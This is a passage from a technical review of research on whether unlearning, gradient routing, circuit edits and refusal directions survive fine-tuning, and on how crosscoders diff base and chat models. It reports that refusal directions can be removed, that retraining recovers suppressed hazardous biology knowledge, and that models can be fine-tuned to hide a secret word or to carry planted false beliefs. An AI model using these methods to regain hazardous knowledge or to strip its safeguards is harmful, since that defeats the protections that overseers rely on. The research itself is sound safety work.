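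The results were weaker on a real model. On Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model had seen in pretraining. That's plausible, but nobody has yet shown that more distillation would fix the problem. The task was also harder, because hazardous biology is much harder to separate from ordinary biology than Korean is from English.

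### Confining a topic to weights that can be deleted

Another option is to confine what the model learns about the unwanted topic to a chosen part of the network, then delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which masks gradients during training so that data on the topic can change only the chosen part.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM) and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Training then followed three rules:

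- Text labelled as biology runs through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that is confidently labelled as something else runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero for good.

SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it doesn't need complete labels. If a filter misses a biology article, the model can learn from it. With SGTM, the reserved weights have already specialised in biology by the time the model sees such an article, and gradient measurements show that unlabelled text on the topic mostly updates those weights. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights,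 the model knew about as much Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 tokens would have taught it, so less than 1% had leaked into the rest of the network. However, the Wikipedia model needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same performance on other subjects.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a separate small module to each feed-forward layer for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Since a developer can switch each module on or off, one training run provides 16 combinations of topics. Models with modules removed closely matched models trained on filtered data, even after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed topic. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an ordinary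 unlearning method.

Missing labels again made a large difference. When only half the data had labels, the model without its modules predicted text on the removed topics as well as a normal model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would preserve or erode this separation, so the method's value for a finished assistant is still uncertain. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing during fine-tuning, with models of 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in SFT.

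### How much text it takes to catch up

Shilov and colleagues measured how much text on the removed topic a model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did the same for medicine in a 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters | Medicine, 1 billion parameters |
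|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 | 0.15 |
| Filtering whole documents | 85 to 92 | 0.10 |
| Filtering single tokens | – | 0.23 |
| SGTM | 92 | – |
| Suppression during pretraining | – | 2.09 |

The two columns differ greatly in how durable they make filtering look. In the Wikipedia experiment, biology made up 3.7% of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million. The strictly filtered model needs 92 million tokens to catch up, about two thirds of the original amount. In the medical experiment, the filtered model caught up after reading a tiny fraction of that.

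Much of this difference probably comes from how the experiments measured catching up. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned on PubMed, a collection of medical research, and measured how well the model predicted other PubMed text. But their unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it had no particular training in PubMed's style either. A filtered model could close much of the gap by learning that style, without learning much medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already learned the style of the test articles. The RMU figures aren't comparable either, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that was already filtered.

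Their own method takes one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical text after every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining on filtered data. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here the ordinary training keeps repairing the damage. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up as it did with filtering alone, compared with 3 times at 113 million parameters. Its loss on general text hardly changed, although it got somewhat worse at biology questions. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, since the 2.09 million tokens needed to catch up are only 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining.

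Filtering also seems to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one that predicted medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 as much compute as one trained with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 as much as one trained with token filtering.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

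Filtering's main drawback is that it can't be applied to a model that has already been pretrained, and all the gradient-routing methods for pretraining share it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to get around this with REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

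In each layer, REX copies the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text. It then trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, and trains the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. Deleting the copies removes much of the hazardous knowledge, and a light round of RMU suppresses some of what remains. Jin and colleagues then instruction-tuned each model on 250 million tokens, leaving out the life-science parts of the data. The table shows accuracy (%) on WMDP biology before and after this tuning.

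| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| REX | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

In the RMU row, fine-tuning on instruction data with no life-science sections brought back most of what RMU had suppressed, even in recent models with 26 billion parameters or more. This agrees with Doshi and Stickland's finding that unrelated text can undo unlearning, and the fine-tuning is close to what a company would do with a base model. The scores come from the standard WMDP questions, so some of the recovery may be better guessing.

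REX held up much better, though Intern-S2 still regained almost half of the points it had lost. Jin and colleagues also gave REX an advantage that RMU lacked by putting the deleted experts back before instruction tuning and removing them again afterwards. Those experts could take up much of what the model relearned. A developer who does the instruction tuning before release can use this method, but a customer who downloads the public model has to train it without the extra experts. The knowledge left in the other weights might then return faster than these figures suggest.

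## Circuits followed through fine-tuning

Deleting a module removes a topic only if the topic stays in that module, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning would keep it there. The same doubt applies to mechanisms that form on their own in ordinary pretraining. An edit aimed at such a mechanism, or a monitor that reads its activations, is useful in the fine-tuned model only if later training leaves the mechanism in place. Researchers have checked this by tracing circuits, the small sets of components that account for most of a model's performance on one task, before and after fine-tuning.

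### How to find a circuit and check it

A transformer can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its feed-forward layers and attention heads (each attention step consists of several heads working in parallel). A connection, or edge, runs from each node to every later one that reads its output. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

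Researchers use activation patching to find the components that matter. They take a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end with "John", and a corrupted version with a name swapped so that the answer changes. They then run the model on the clean prompt but replace one component's output with its output from the corrupted run. If "John" becomes much less likely, that component matters. Path patching does the same for a single connection between components.

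Researchers then switch off everything outside the proposed circuit by replacing the activations there with averages or with activations from corrupted prompts. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit achieves alone. If the model is right 80% of the time and the circuit 72%, faithfulness is 90%.

A high score shows that these components are enough for the task, but not that the model has no other way to do it. Scores can change with small details of how researchers switch off the other components, and several incompatible circuits can explain the same behaviour (*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). In *GKnow* (2026), a circuit found for one task was more faithful on a second task than the second task's own circuit. A model may therefore still be able to do a task after a faithful circuit for it is removed.

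### Entity tracking uses the same heads after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the base model Llama-7B and three models that developers had made from it by fine-tuning. Each prompt put seven objects in seven labelled boxes and asked what one box contained. The researchers scored each connection by

(p_patched − p_original) / p_original

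where p is the probability of the right object. If patching lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6, the score is −0.25. Starting from the most negative scores, they collected 90 attention heads, then dropped those that contributed less than 1%. This left 72 of the model's 1,024 heads. All the feed-forward layers stayed in.

They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, without adjusting the list.

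| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. Of the three models, Vicuna is the closest to a base model turned into an assistant. Its circuit shows no clear loss, since a two-point gap on 500 questions could be chance. In the arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the whole base model but couldn't account for all the improvement. A new search in those two models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

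The heads also kept their functions. Prakash and colleagues tested what a group of heads passes on by copying its output between prompts with different boxes and objects. Suppose the first prompt asks about its third box, which contains a computer, and the second asks about its first box. If the copied output makes the model answer "computer" to the second prompt, the heads carry the object itself, but if the model answers with the second prompt's third object, they carry a position. In all four models, some heads mainly worked out and passed on the position of the right object, and a later group used that position to fetch the object.

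To locate the improvement, the researchers introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same prompt and copies the output of chosen heads from one into the other. When they copied the output of the object-fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama, Llama became as accurate as the fine-tuned model. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. This worked only because the models still encoded information similarly enough after fine-tuning for Llama to use the other model's activations.

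It is less clear which weights made the difference. The object-fetching heads come last in the chain, so their output already includes any improvement made earlier. The heads were also chosen from the larger circuits, so some of the copied output may have come from heads outside the base model's circuit.

### Learning arithmetic changes more of the connections

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning on tasks that a base model does badly, whereas Llama could already track entities fairly well. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the accuracy of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 18% to as much as 81% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 93% on continuing number sequences.

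Patching every edge separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated each edge's importance. They multiplied the difference between its clean and corrupted activations by the average gradient at five points between the two. They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, and ran this search before training and at ten checkpoints during it. Faithfulness stayed above 80% on most tasks. The exception was addition and subtraction, where it was 77.52% before training in the main experiment and above 70% with larger numbers.

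These scores don't show that the base model's circuit survived, because Wang and colleagues searched for a new circuit at every checkpoint, whereas Prakash and colleagues tested the base model's circuit in fine-tuned models. A score above 80% at the end means that the trained model has a faithful circuit, which could be quite different from the base model's.

The researchers measured how much the circuit changed by counting the edges and components that entered or left it between consecutive checkpoints, then dividing each count by the number in the first circuit. On average, edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The pattern was the same with full fine-tuning and in two other models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

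Some of this difference comes from how the circuit is defined. A component leaves the circuit only when all of its edges fall out of the top 5%, but an edge near the cutoff can leave after a tiny change in its score. Noise in the scores would therefore replace more edges than components. A useful control would be to run the search twice on the same model, with different samples of questions, and count how many edges change.

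The changes in the edges do seem to contain some real information, because the researchers used them to improve training. When they gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they gave the same number of extra weights to five random layers.

The two studies may describe models with different starting points. Fine-tuning can strengthen a mechanism that already works, but more has to be learned when the model starts out mostly wrong. Running Pythia's original circuits inside the fine-tuned models would test this. Changes elsewhere in the network also matter for unlearning research. *CLUE* (2025), which uses circuits to choose what to unlearn, leaves out the TOFU benchmark because TOFU's initial fine-tuning alters the circuits for unrelated tasks.

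### A circuit strengthened, damaged and restored

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, followed the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for prompts like the one about John and Mary. The model has only about 0.1 billion parameters. In this circuit, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and other heads steer them away from the name that occurs twice. Backup heads take over if the name movers fail.

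They measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the repeated one. The original model's gap was 3.55, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The table shows the results of training it on 6,360 such sentences. The original circuit's figures are calculated from the reported contribution of new heads, assuming those heads helped.

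| Passes through the data | Full model | Original circuit alone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 5.02 | 79% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 9.30 | 80% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 13.78 | 89% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.08 | 98% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.24 | 98% |

Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification and name the growing number of heads as one of its main causes. But by their own figures, new heads mattered mostly in the early passes, and after 25 passes the old heads accounted for nearly all of the effect. One name mover, for example, came to attend less to the repeated name. A former backup head became a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

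Training on other material did not destroy the mechanism. A version of GPT-2 tuned on instructions had a logit difference of 5.39, one tuned on mathematical papers 4.5, and one tuned on Wikipedia text 3.46. Such training is closer to what happens to a base model in practice. However, the researchers searched for a new circuit in each version.

Training on wrong answers then damaged the circuit. When the sentences ended with the repeated name, the logit difference fell to −11.06 within five passes, and the name movers promoted the wrong name. When the sentences ended with a new random name, the name movers lost their ability to copy, though the right name was still barely ahead after three passes. In both cases, most of the damage was in the heads of the original circuit. Training on sentences in which a random name replaced the second mention of the repeated name had no noticeable effect.

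Retraining on correct sentences restored performance. The restored circuit has mostly the same heads in their old roles, but it is stronger than before and includes some new heads. Its faithfulness was 95% after recovery from one kind of damage and 96% after recovery from the other. The same sequence of strengthening, damage and recovery occurred in a circuit that completes a range of years with a later year.

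The experiment doesn't show whether the old mechanism survived the damage or the model learned it again. The correct sentences teach the task directly, so training on them is like retraining an unlearned model on the facts it was supposed to forget. One could randomise the weights of the circuit's heads in a second copy of the model and compare how fast the two recover. If the damaged model recovered much faster, the old weights must still have held something useful.

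### An edit can fail because the circuit survives

These studies followed mechanisms that later training either rewarded or put little pressure on. Their findings may not apply to an edit that removes a mechanism the later training task depends on. Gradient descent makes the changes that reduce error fastest, and adjusting heads that already attend to the right words is usually faster than building new ones. Fine-tuning can therefore reuse old circuits and restore a mechanism that someone has tried to remove.

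Removing a component may not remove the behavior it supports, even before any retraining. When researchers switch off a name mover head in GPT-2 small, backup heads immediately take over its function. Chhabra and colleagues found that this self-repair increased during fine-tuning, at least for a time.

The unlearning results of McKinney and colleagues also fit this distinction. Fine-tuning weakened the unlearning, but adding the stored update to a fine-tuned model lowered its score on hazardous biology, even when that model had trained directly on the forget set. The old update should have had little effect if the knowledge had moved to quite different weights, so the mechanism apparently stayed where it was.

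The same persistence helps a monitor, but the monitor may need recalibrating after fine-tuning. Training on the name task raised the logit difference from 3.55 to 26.83 while the circuit kept its function, so a warning threshold set on the base model could be badly wrong for the fine-tuned model.

All of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model in the three studies had 7 billion parameters, and the only one in which researchers damaged a circuit and then restored it had about 100 million. Larger models may have more redundant routes, which would make a single circuit a less reliable target.

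### Retraining after edits to a chosen mechanism

How well an edit withstands retraining depends partly on which part of the mechanism it changes. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared two places to edit facts about which sport athletes play: the layers that look the fact up and add it to the running vector, and the later components that turn it into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output, including the causal tracing behind ROME, tend to select the later components. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations and looked for the layers where the classifiers quickly became able to identify the right sport.

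In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they fine-tuned only the selected components to give 16 or 64 athletes a false sport. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half these athletes and tested it on the other half, as Deeb and Roger had done with other facts. Up to 63% of the lost knowledge came back when causal tracing had selected the components, compared with about 20% when the edits were to the lookup layers.

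The activations are further evidence that edits chosen by causal tracing mostly masked the fact. After those edits, a classifier could still read the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly, but after edits to the lookup layers it often could not.

The retraining result comes from a single task, with only 8 or 32 athletes in each test. When the researchers gave every player of one sport the same false answer, the models could infer the remaining answers from the retraining examples, so the test was uninformative. On CounterFact, retraining restored almost none of the original answers, whichever components the researchers had edited. This is encouraging for edits in general but doesn't show which components are better to edit.

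Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, extended the approach to hazardous knowledge in three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, LOCUS, uses pairs of prompts on the same topic, one hazardous and one harmless. It patches activations between them in both directions to find which modules are necessary for the hazardous answer and which can produce it. The top fifth of modules accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect, depending on the model, so the knowledge was concentrated in these modules but extended well beyond them.

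LOCUS then changes a small share of the weights in those modules, avoiding directions that matter for other abilities. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered average accuracy on the WMDP questions from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. During later training on the hazardous topics, accuracy recovered more slowly after LOCUS than after the other methods, but it still rose substantially. Das and Roy describe this as delayed recovery and do not claim to have deleted the knowledge. Since the later training covered the same topics, some of the rise could be new learning.

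None of these tests can check whether an edit reached the weights that store the facts. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, made models in which they knew where those weights were. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text about invented people. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, and let the text about a group change only that group's weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three kept.

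The researchers then measured how well unlearning targeted the weights that stored information about the forgotten people. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, a variant of NPO called SimNPO, scored 0.515. Gradient difference scored 0.915 when the researchers specified which weights to change.

They next trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other invented people, then prompted them 200 times for each forgotten address. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit or another method that first locates the relevant modules leaked many addresses. Those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with the informed version of gradient difference leaked the fewest. Deeb and Roger had found that ordinary gradient difference mostly hid pretrained facts rather than removing them, so this result suggests that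 targeting the right weights can help even a simple method's unlearning survive fine-tuning.

Precision explains only part of this result. SimNPO's changes were hardly more precise than random ones, yet it held up fairly well in this test, and on phone and driver's licence numbers it did as well as the informed method. The invented people were also added to the model late, which may have made them easier to remove.

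Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store a fact in any small set of weights. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology data. An edit to a base model trained in the ordinary way has to rely on an estimate of where the knowledge is stored.

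## What changes inside a model between its base and chat versions

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after training, so researchers can use it to check whether facts stay where the base model stored them. If post-training rewrites stored knowledge, it will probably destroy most edits too. Edits are more likely to survive if post-training mostly builds on what the base model already has.

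### Facts stay in roughly the same places

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their finished chat versions and with versions trained only by SFT. They used a variant of causal tracing in which the model labels statements as true or false. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one with a different subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied one activation vector at a time from the true run into the false run and measured how far this moved the answer towards "TRUE". They averaged the results over many pairs to produce a map with a score for each layer and token position.

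In the Llama models, the maps before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. One set came from the SFT data, so the result also holds for facts the models saw again during post-training.

The correlation probably makes the maps look more alike than they are. The researchers first set every score in the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps agree wherever both scores were low. Some positions still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the maps are averages, they also show where the model processes facts about cities in general, not where it stores a particular fact. Comparing Llama's map with Mistral's would show how much of the agreement is common to all models of this kind.

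In a second experiment, which is more relevant to edits, the researchers copied activations from the base model into the post-trained one, and the facts almost always transferred. Copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training had apparently added new ways to represent facts and left the model able to use the old ones. An edit such as ROME's makes a layer output a new value, so this result suggests that the later layers of a chat model could still read that value.

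Du and colleagues therefore propose developing edits on a base model and transferring them to its chat version. That would be a form of grafting, so the edits would not have to survive post-training. Instruction tuning destroyed most of Wen and Zhang's ROME edits, so a model can apparently keep its facts in the same places and still lose an edit made there.

### Truthfulness carries over, but refusal mostly does not

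Du and colleagues also looked for directions in the activations that correspond to truthfulness and refusal. For truthfulness, they subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. A classifier built from the base model's direction used the chat model's activations to label statements as true or false. Its accuracy was 81% to 99% on six datasets, within 4 points of a classifier built from the chat model's own direction. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as adding or subtracting the chat model's own direction.

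They found the refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of requests the Llama chat model refused when they removed a direction from its activations or added one.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98 | 0 |
| Chat model | 1 | 100 |
| SFT model | 36 | 98 |
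| Base model | 95 | 8 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model, but the SFT model refused 85% of harmless requests when the researchers added this direction. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, so its direction may mostly reflect the harmful topic rather than the decision to refuse.

A steering edit along a base model's truthfulness direction would therefore probably still point in the right direction after post-training, but an edit along its refusal direction probably would not. Glass and colleagues avoided this problem by editing models that were already instruction-tuned.

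Chat models also differ from base models in how confident their predictions are. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", units in the last feed-forward layer that change a prediction's confidence without changing which token ranks first. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the difference.

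### DPO left the toxic components in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example of training that leaves an unwanted ability in the weights, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium (about 0.35 billion parameters) write less toxic text. In the key-value picture of a feed-forward layer, some of the model's value vectors promote insults and obscenities. DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but these value vectors hardly changed. Every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version.

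The toxic vectors had become less active because small changes spread over the earlier layers had shifted the running vector so that it matched the toxic keys less well. To undo this, the researchers multiplied just seven of those keys by ten. For example, if the shift had lowered a key's matching score from 1 to 0.1, multiplying the key by ten would restore the score to 1. The toxicity score rose to 0.458. In this report's terms, DPO had masked the toxic behaviour. A missing control is to enlarge the same keys in the original model, which would show how much toxicity the enlargement adds by itself.

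Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) revised this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations. This produced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2.5% to 16.5% in the newer models. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons came to contribute less to toxicity, and the rest contributed more.

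The newer study confirms that DPO barely changes the value vectors, but it makes the masking look more fragile. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network could bring the toxicity back. They did not test this by fine-tuning the models further, but their suggestion would fit the return of unlearned knowledge after training on unrelated text.

Sasaki (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, offers a theory of why DPO changes so few weights. For one pair of answers, the gradient of the DPO loss is

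−β(1 − σ(βm))(∇log p₊ − ∇log p₋)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, m is how much training has widened the gap between their logarithms, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The terms in the last bracket cancel for any weight that would need the same change to make either answer more likely. The gradient also shrinks once the model has learned to separate the two answers. When βm reaches 4, the factor 1 − σ(βm) is 0.018.

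Experiments on GPT-2 and three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported both parts of the theory. In GPT-2, DPO caused up to 35 times less interference between tasks than SFT did. DPO might plausibly also disturb an unrelated edit less, but Sasaki did not test edits. A cosine similarity of 0.99 would not show that an edit had survived, because it allows a change about 14% as large as the original weights, and the edit could be smaller than that.

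Behaviour learned in SFT can also outlast preference training. The developers of the Tülu 3 models published checkpoints from the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used these checkpoints to track unintended behaviours learned from the SFT data. It reports that these behaviours sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker in the later stages, with no clear pattern, but generally did not disappear.

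### One dictionary for two models

The studies so far looked for changes in places chosen in advance. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a broader method, the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features shared by two models. A feature is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to a single concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at a middle layer and computes a strength fⱼ for each of 73,728 features. Only about 100 features are active at a time. The crosscoder then reconstructs the two activation vectors as

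base ≈ Σ fⱼbⱼ

chat ≈ Σ fⱼcⱼ

leaving out constant terms. The strengths are the same for both models, but each feature has one vector for the base model, bⱼ, and another for the chat model, cⱼ. If a feature is useless for reconstructing the base model's activations, bⱼ should shrink to almost nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

Δ = ½(1 + (|c| − |b|) / max(|c|, |b|))

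A feature scores 0.5 when b and c are equally long. Features that score from 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared. Those that score 0.9 or more count as chat-only, and their b is at most a fifth as long as their c.

### How old features came to look new

The original crosscoder keeps most features inactive by adding an L1 penalty, λf(|b| + |c|), to the loss for each feature. Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only.

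They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that the base model uses a concept with strength s. If f stays fixed, the crosscoder chooses the length b that minimises

(fb − fs)² + λfb

The solution for a concept's length is b = s − λ/(2f), or zero if that is negative, where s is the concept's strength in the model. If λ/(2f) is 0.3, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model gets lengths of 0.7 and 0. It then looks completely new in the chat model, although the base model already used it.

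The second error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents one concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature adds λf(|b| + |c|) to the penalty, while a base-only and a chat-only feature that are active together add λf|b| + λf|c|. These totals are equal, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

To check for these errors, the researchers calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only feature would best fit the base model's activations and how much would best fit the chat model's. The ratio of the base amount to the chat amount is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, where decoupling appears, and for the part it misses, where shrinkage appears.

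They correct this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text. BatchTopK doesn't penalise vector length directly, and representing one concept by two features now uses up two of the fixed number of places. The table shows how many features looked specific to the fine-tuned model, with the share that were false (a ratio above 0.6) in brackets.

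| Models compared | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67.1%) | 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (49.5%) | 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58.1%) | 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (95.5%) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 (98.3%) | 0 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma classed 62,373 features as shared by the base and chat models. Its chat-only features included ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The chat-only features relate more to handling a conversation than to new facts about the world, which supports the view that post-training mostly builds on what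 the base model has.

The 134 features do not include everything that chat training changed. Among the 3,176 most chat-specific features from each crosscoder, 979 of the BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 of the L1 features. The dictionaries also missed much of the difference between the models. When the researchers used all the features to turn the base model's activations into those of the chat model, they closed 78% of the gap in predictions for the first nine tokens of an answer, but only 59% for whole answers. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

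A standard crosscoder can also miss real differences between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that it favours shared features because they help it reconstruct both models at once. When they reserved some features for each model alone, the crosscoder found more of the real differences in an artificial test with known answers, but usually also produced more false ones. The zeros in the table above therefore don't mean that medical training or reinforcement learning added nothing.

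Crosscoder results also suggest that SFT changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. Shi, Han and colleagues (*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, 2026) trained two Qwen base models with each method, using the same data. Most features remained shared, but SFT quickly added many specialised ones, while reinforcement learning made smaller and more gradual changes. Their crosscoder used the L1 penalty, so some features that looked new may not actually be new.

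### Two runs of the same training also differ

Some differences between a base model and its trained version would not recur if the developer repeated the training. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured these by repeating the training of Qwen3-1.7B with different random seeds. For each model, they listed the 10,000 strongest links between layer 14 features and layer 22 features that were active on the same texts. The table shows how many links differed, calculated from the distances they report.

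| Training | Base model and trained model | Two trained models |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 updates | 294 to 317 | 175 to 194 |
| DPO, 29 updates | 161 to 181 | 154 to 170 |
| GRPO, 100 to 300 updates | 172 to 197 | 180 to 201 |

SFT clearly changed the model more than the choice of seed did, and the same was true in Llama 3.1 8B. The change from DPO was barely distinguishable from the difference between two runs, and the change from GRPO was not distinguishable at all. GRPO had still taught the model its task, so a diff can miss real changes. The training runs were very light, and the changes from a full post-training run would presumably be easier to detect.

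The same problem would affect a search for a surviving edit. If the features related to an edited fact changed after instruction tuning, researchers would need several runs to show that the training consistently causes the change.

### Finding the features behind a planted fact

An edit or a planted fact is a much smaller change than chat training, and an ordinary crosscoder easily misses it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version for such cases. If a is an activation vector in the base model and b the corresponding one in the fine-tuned model, they add a term to the loss:

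‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base)z‖²

Here W_ft and W_base contain the feature vectors for the two models, and z contains the feature strengths, with the features reserved for shared concepts set to zero. Only the other features, 80% of the dictionary, can therefore account for the difference between the models. To make that difference easier to find, the researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers.

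The researchers tested this on ten models from four kinds of narrow fine-tuning. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and one had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data, or had picked up a preference from sequences of numbers. The researchers examined the three features in each model that looked most specific to the fine-tuned version. They report finding features that caused the trained behaviour in all four kinds of fine-tuning, and adding or subtracting such features strengthened or weakened the behaviour. In a model trained on a false claim about abortion, for example, one feature was most active on text about abortion votes in Kansas. The method did better than others based on sparse features and about as well as a simpler one that examines activation differences directly.

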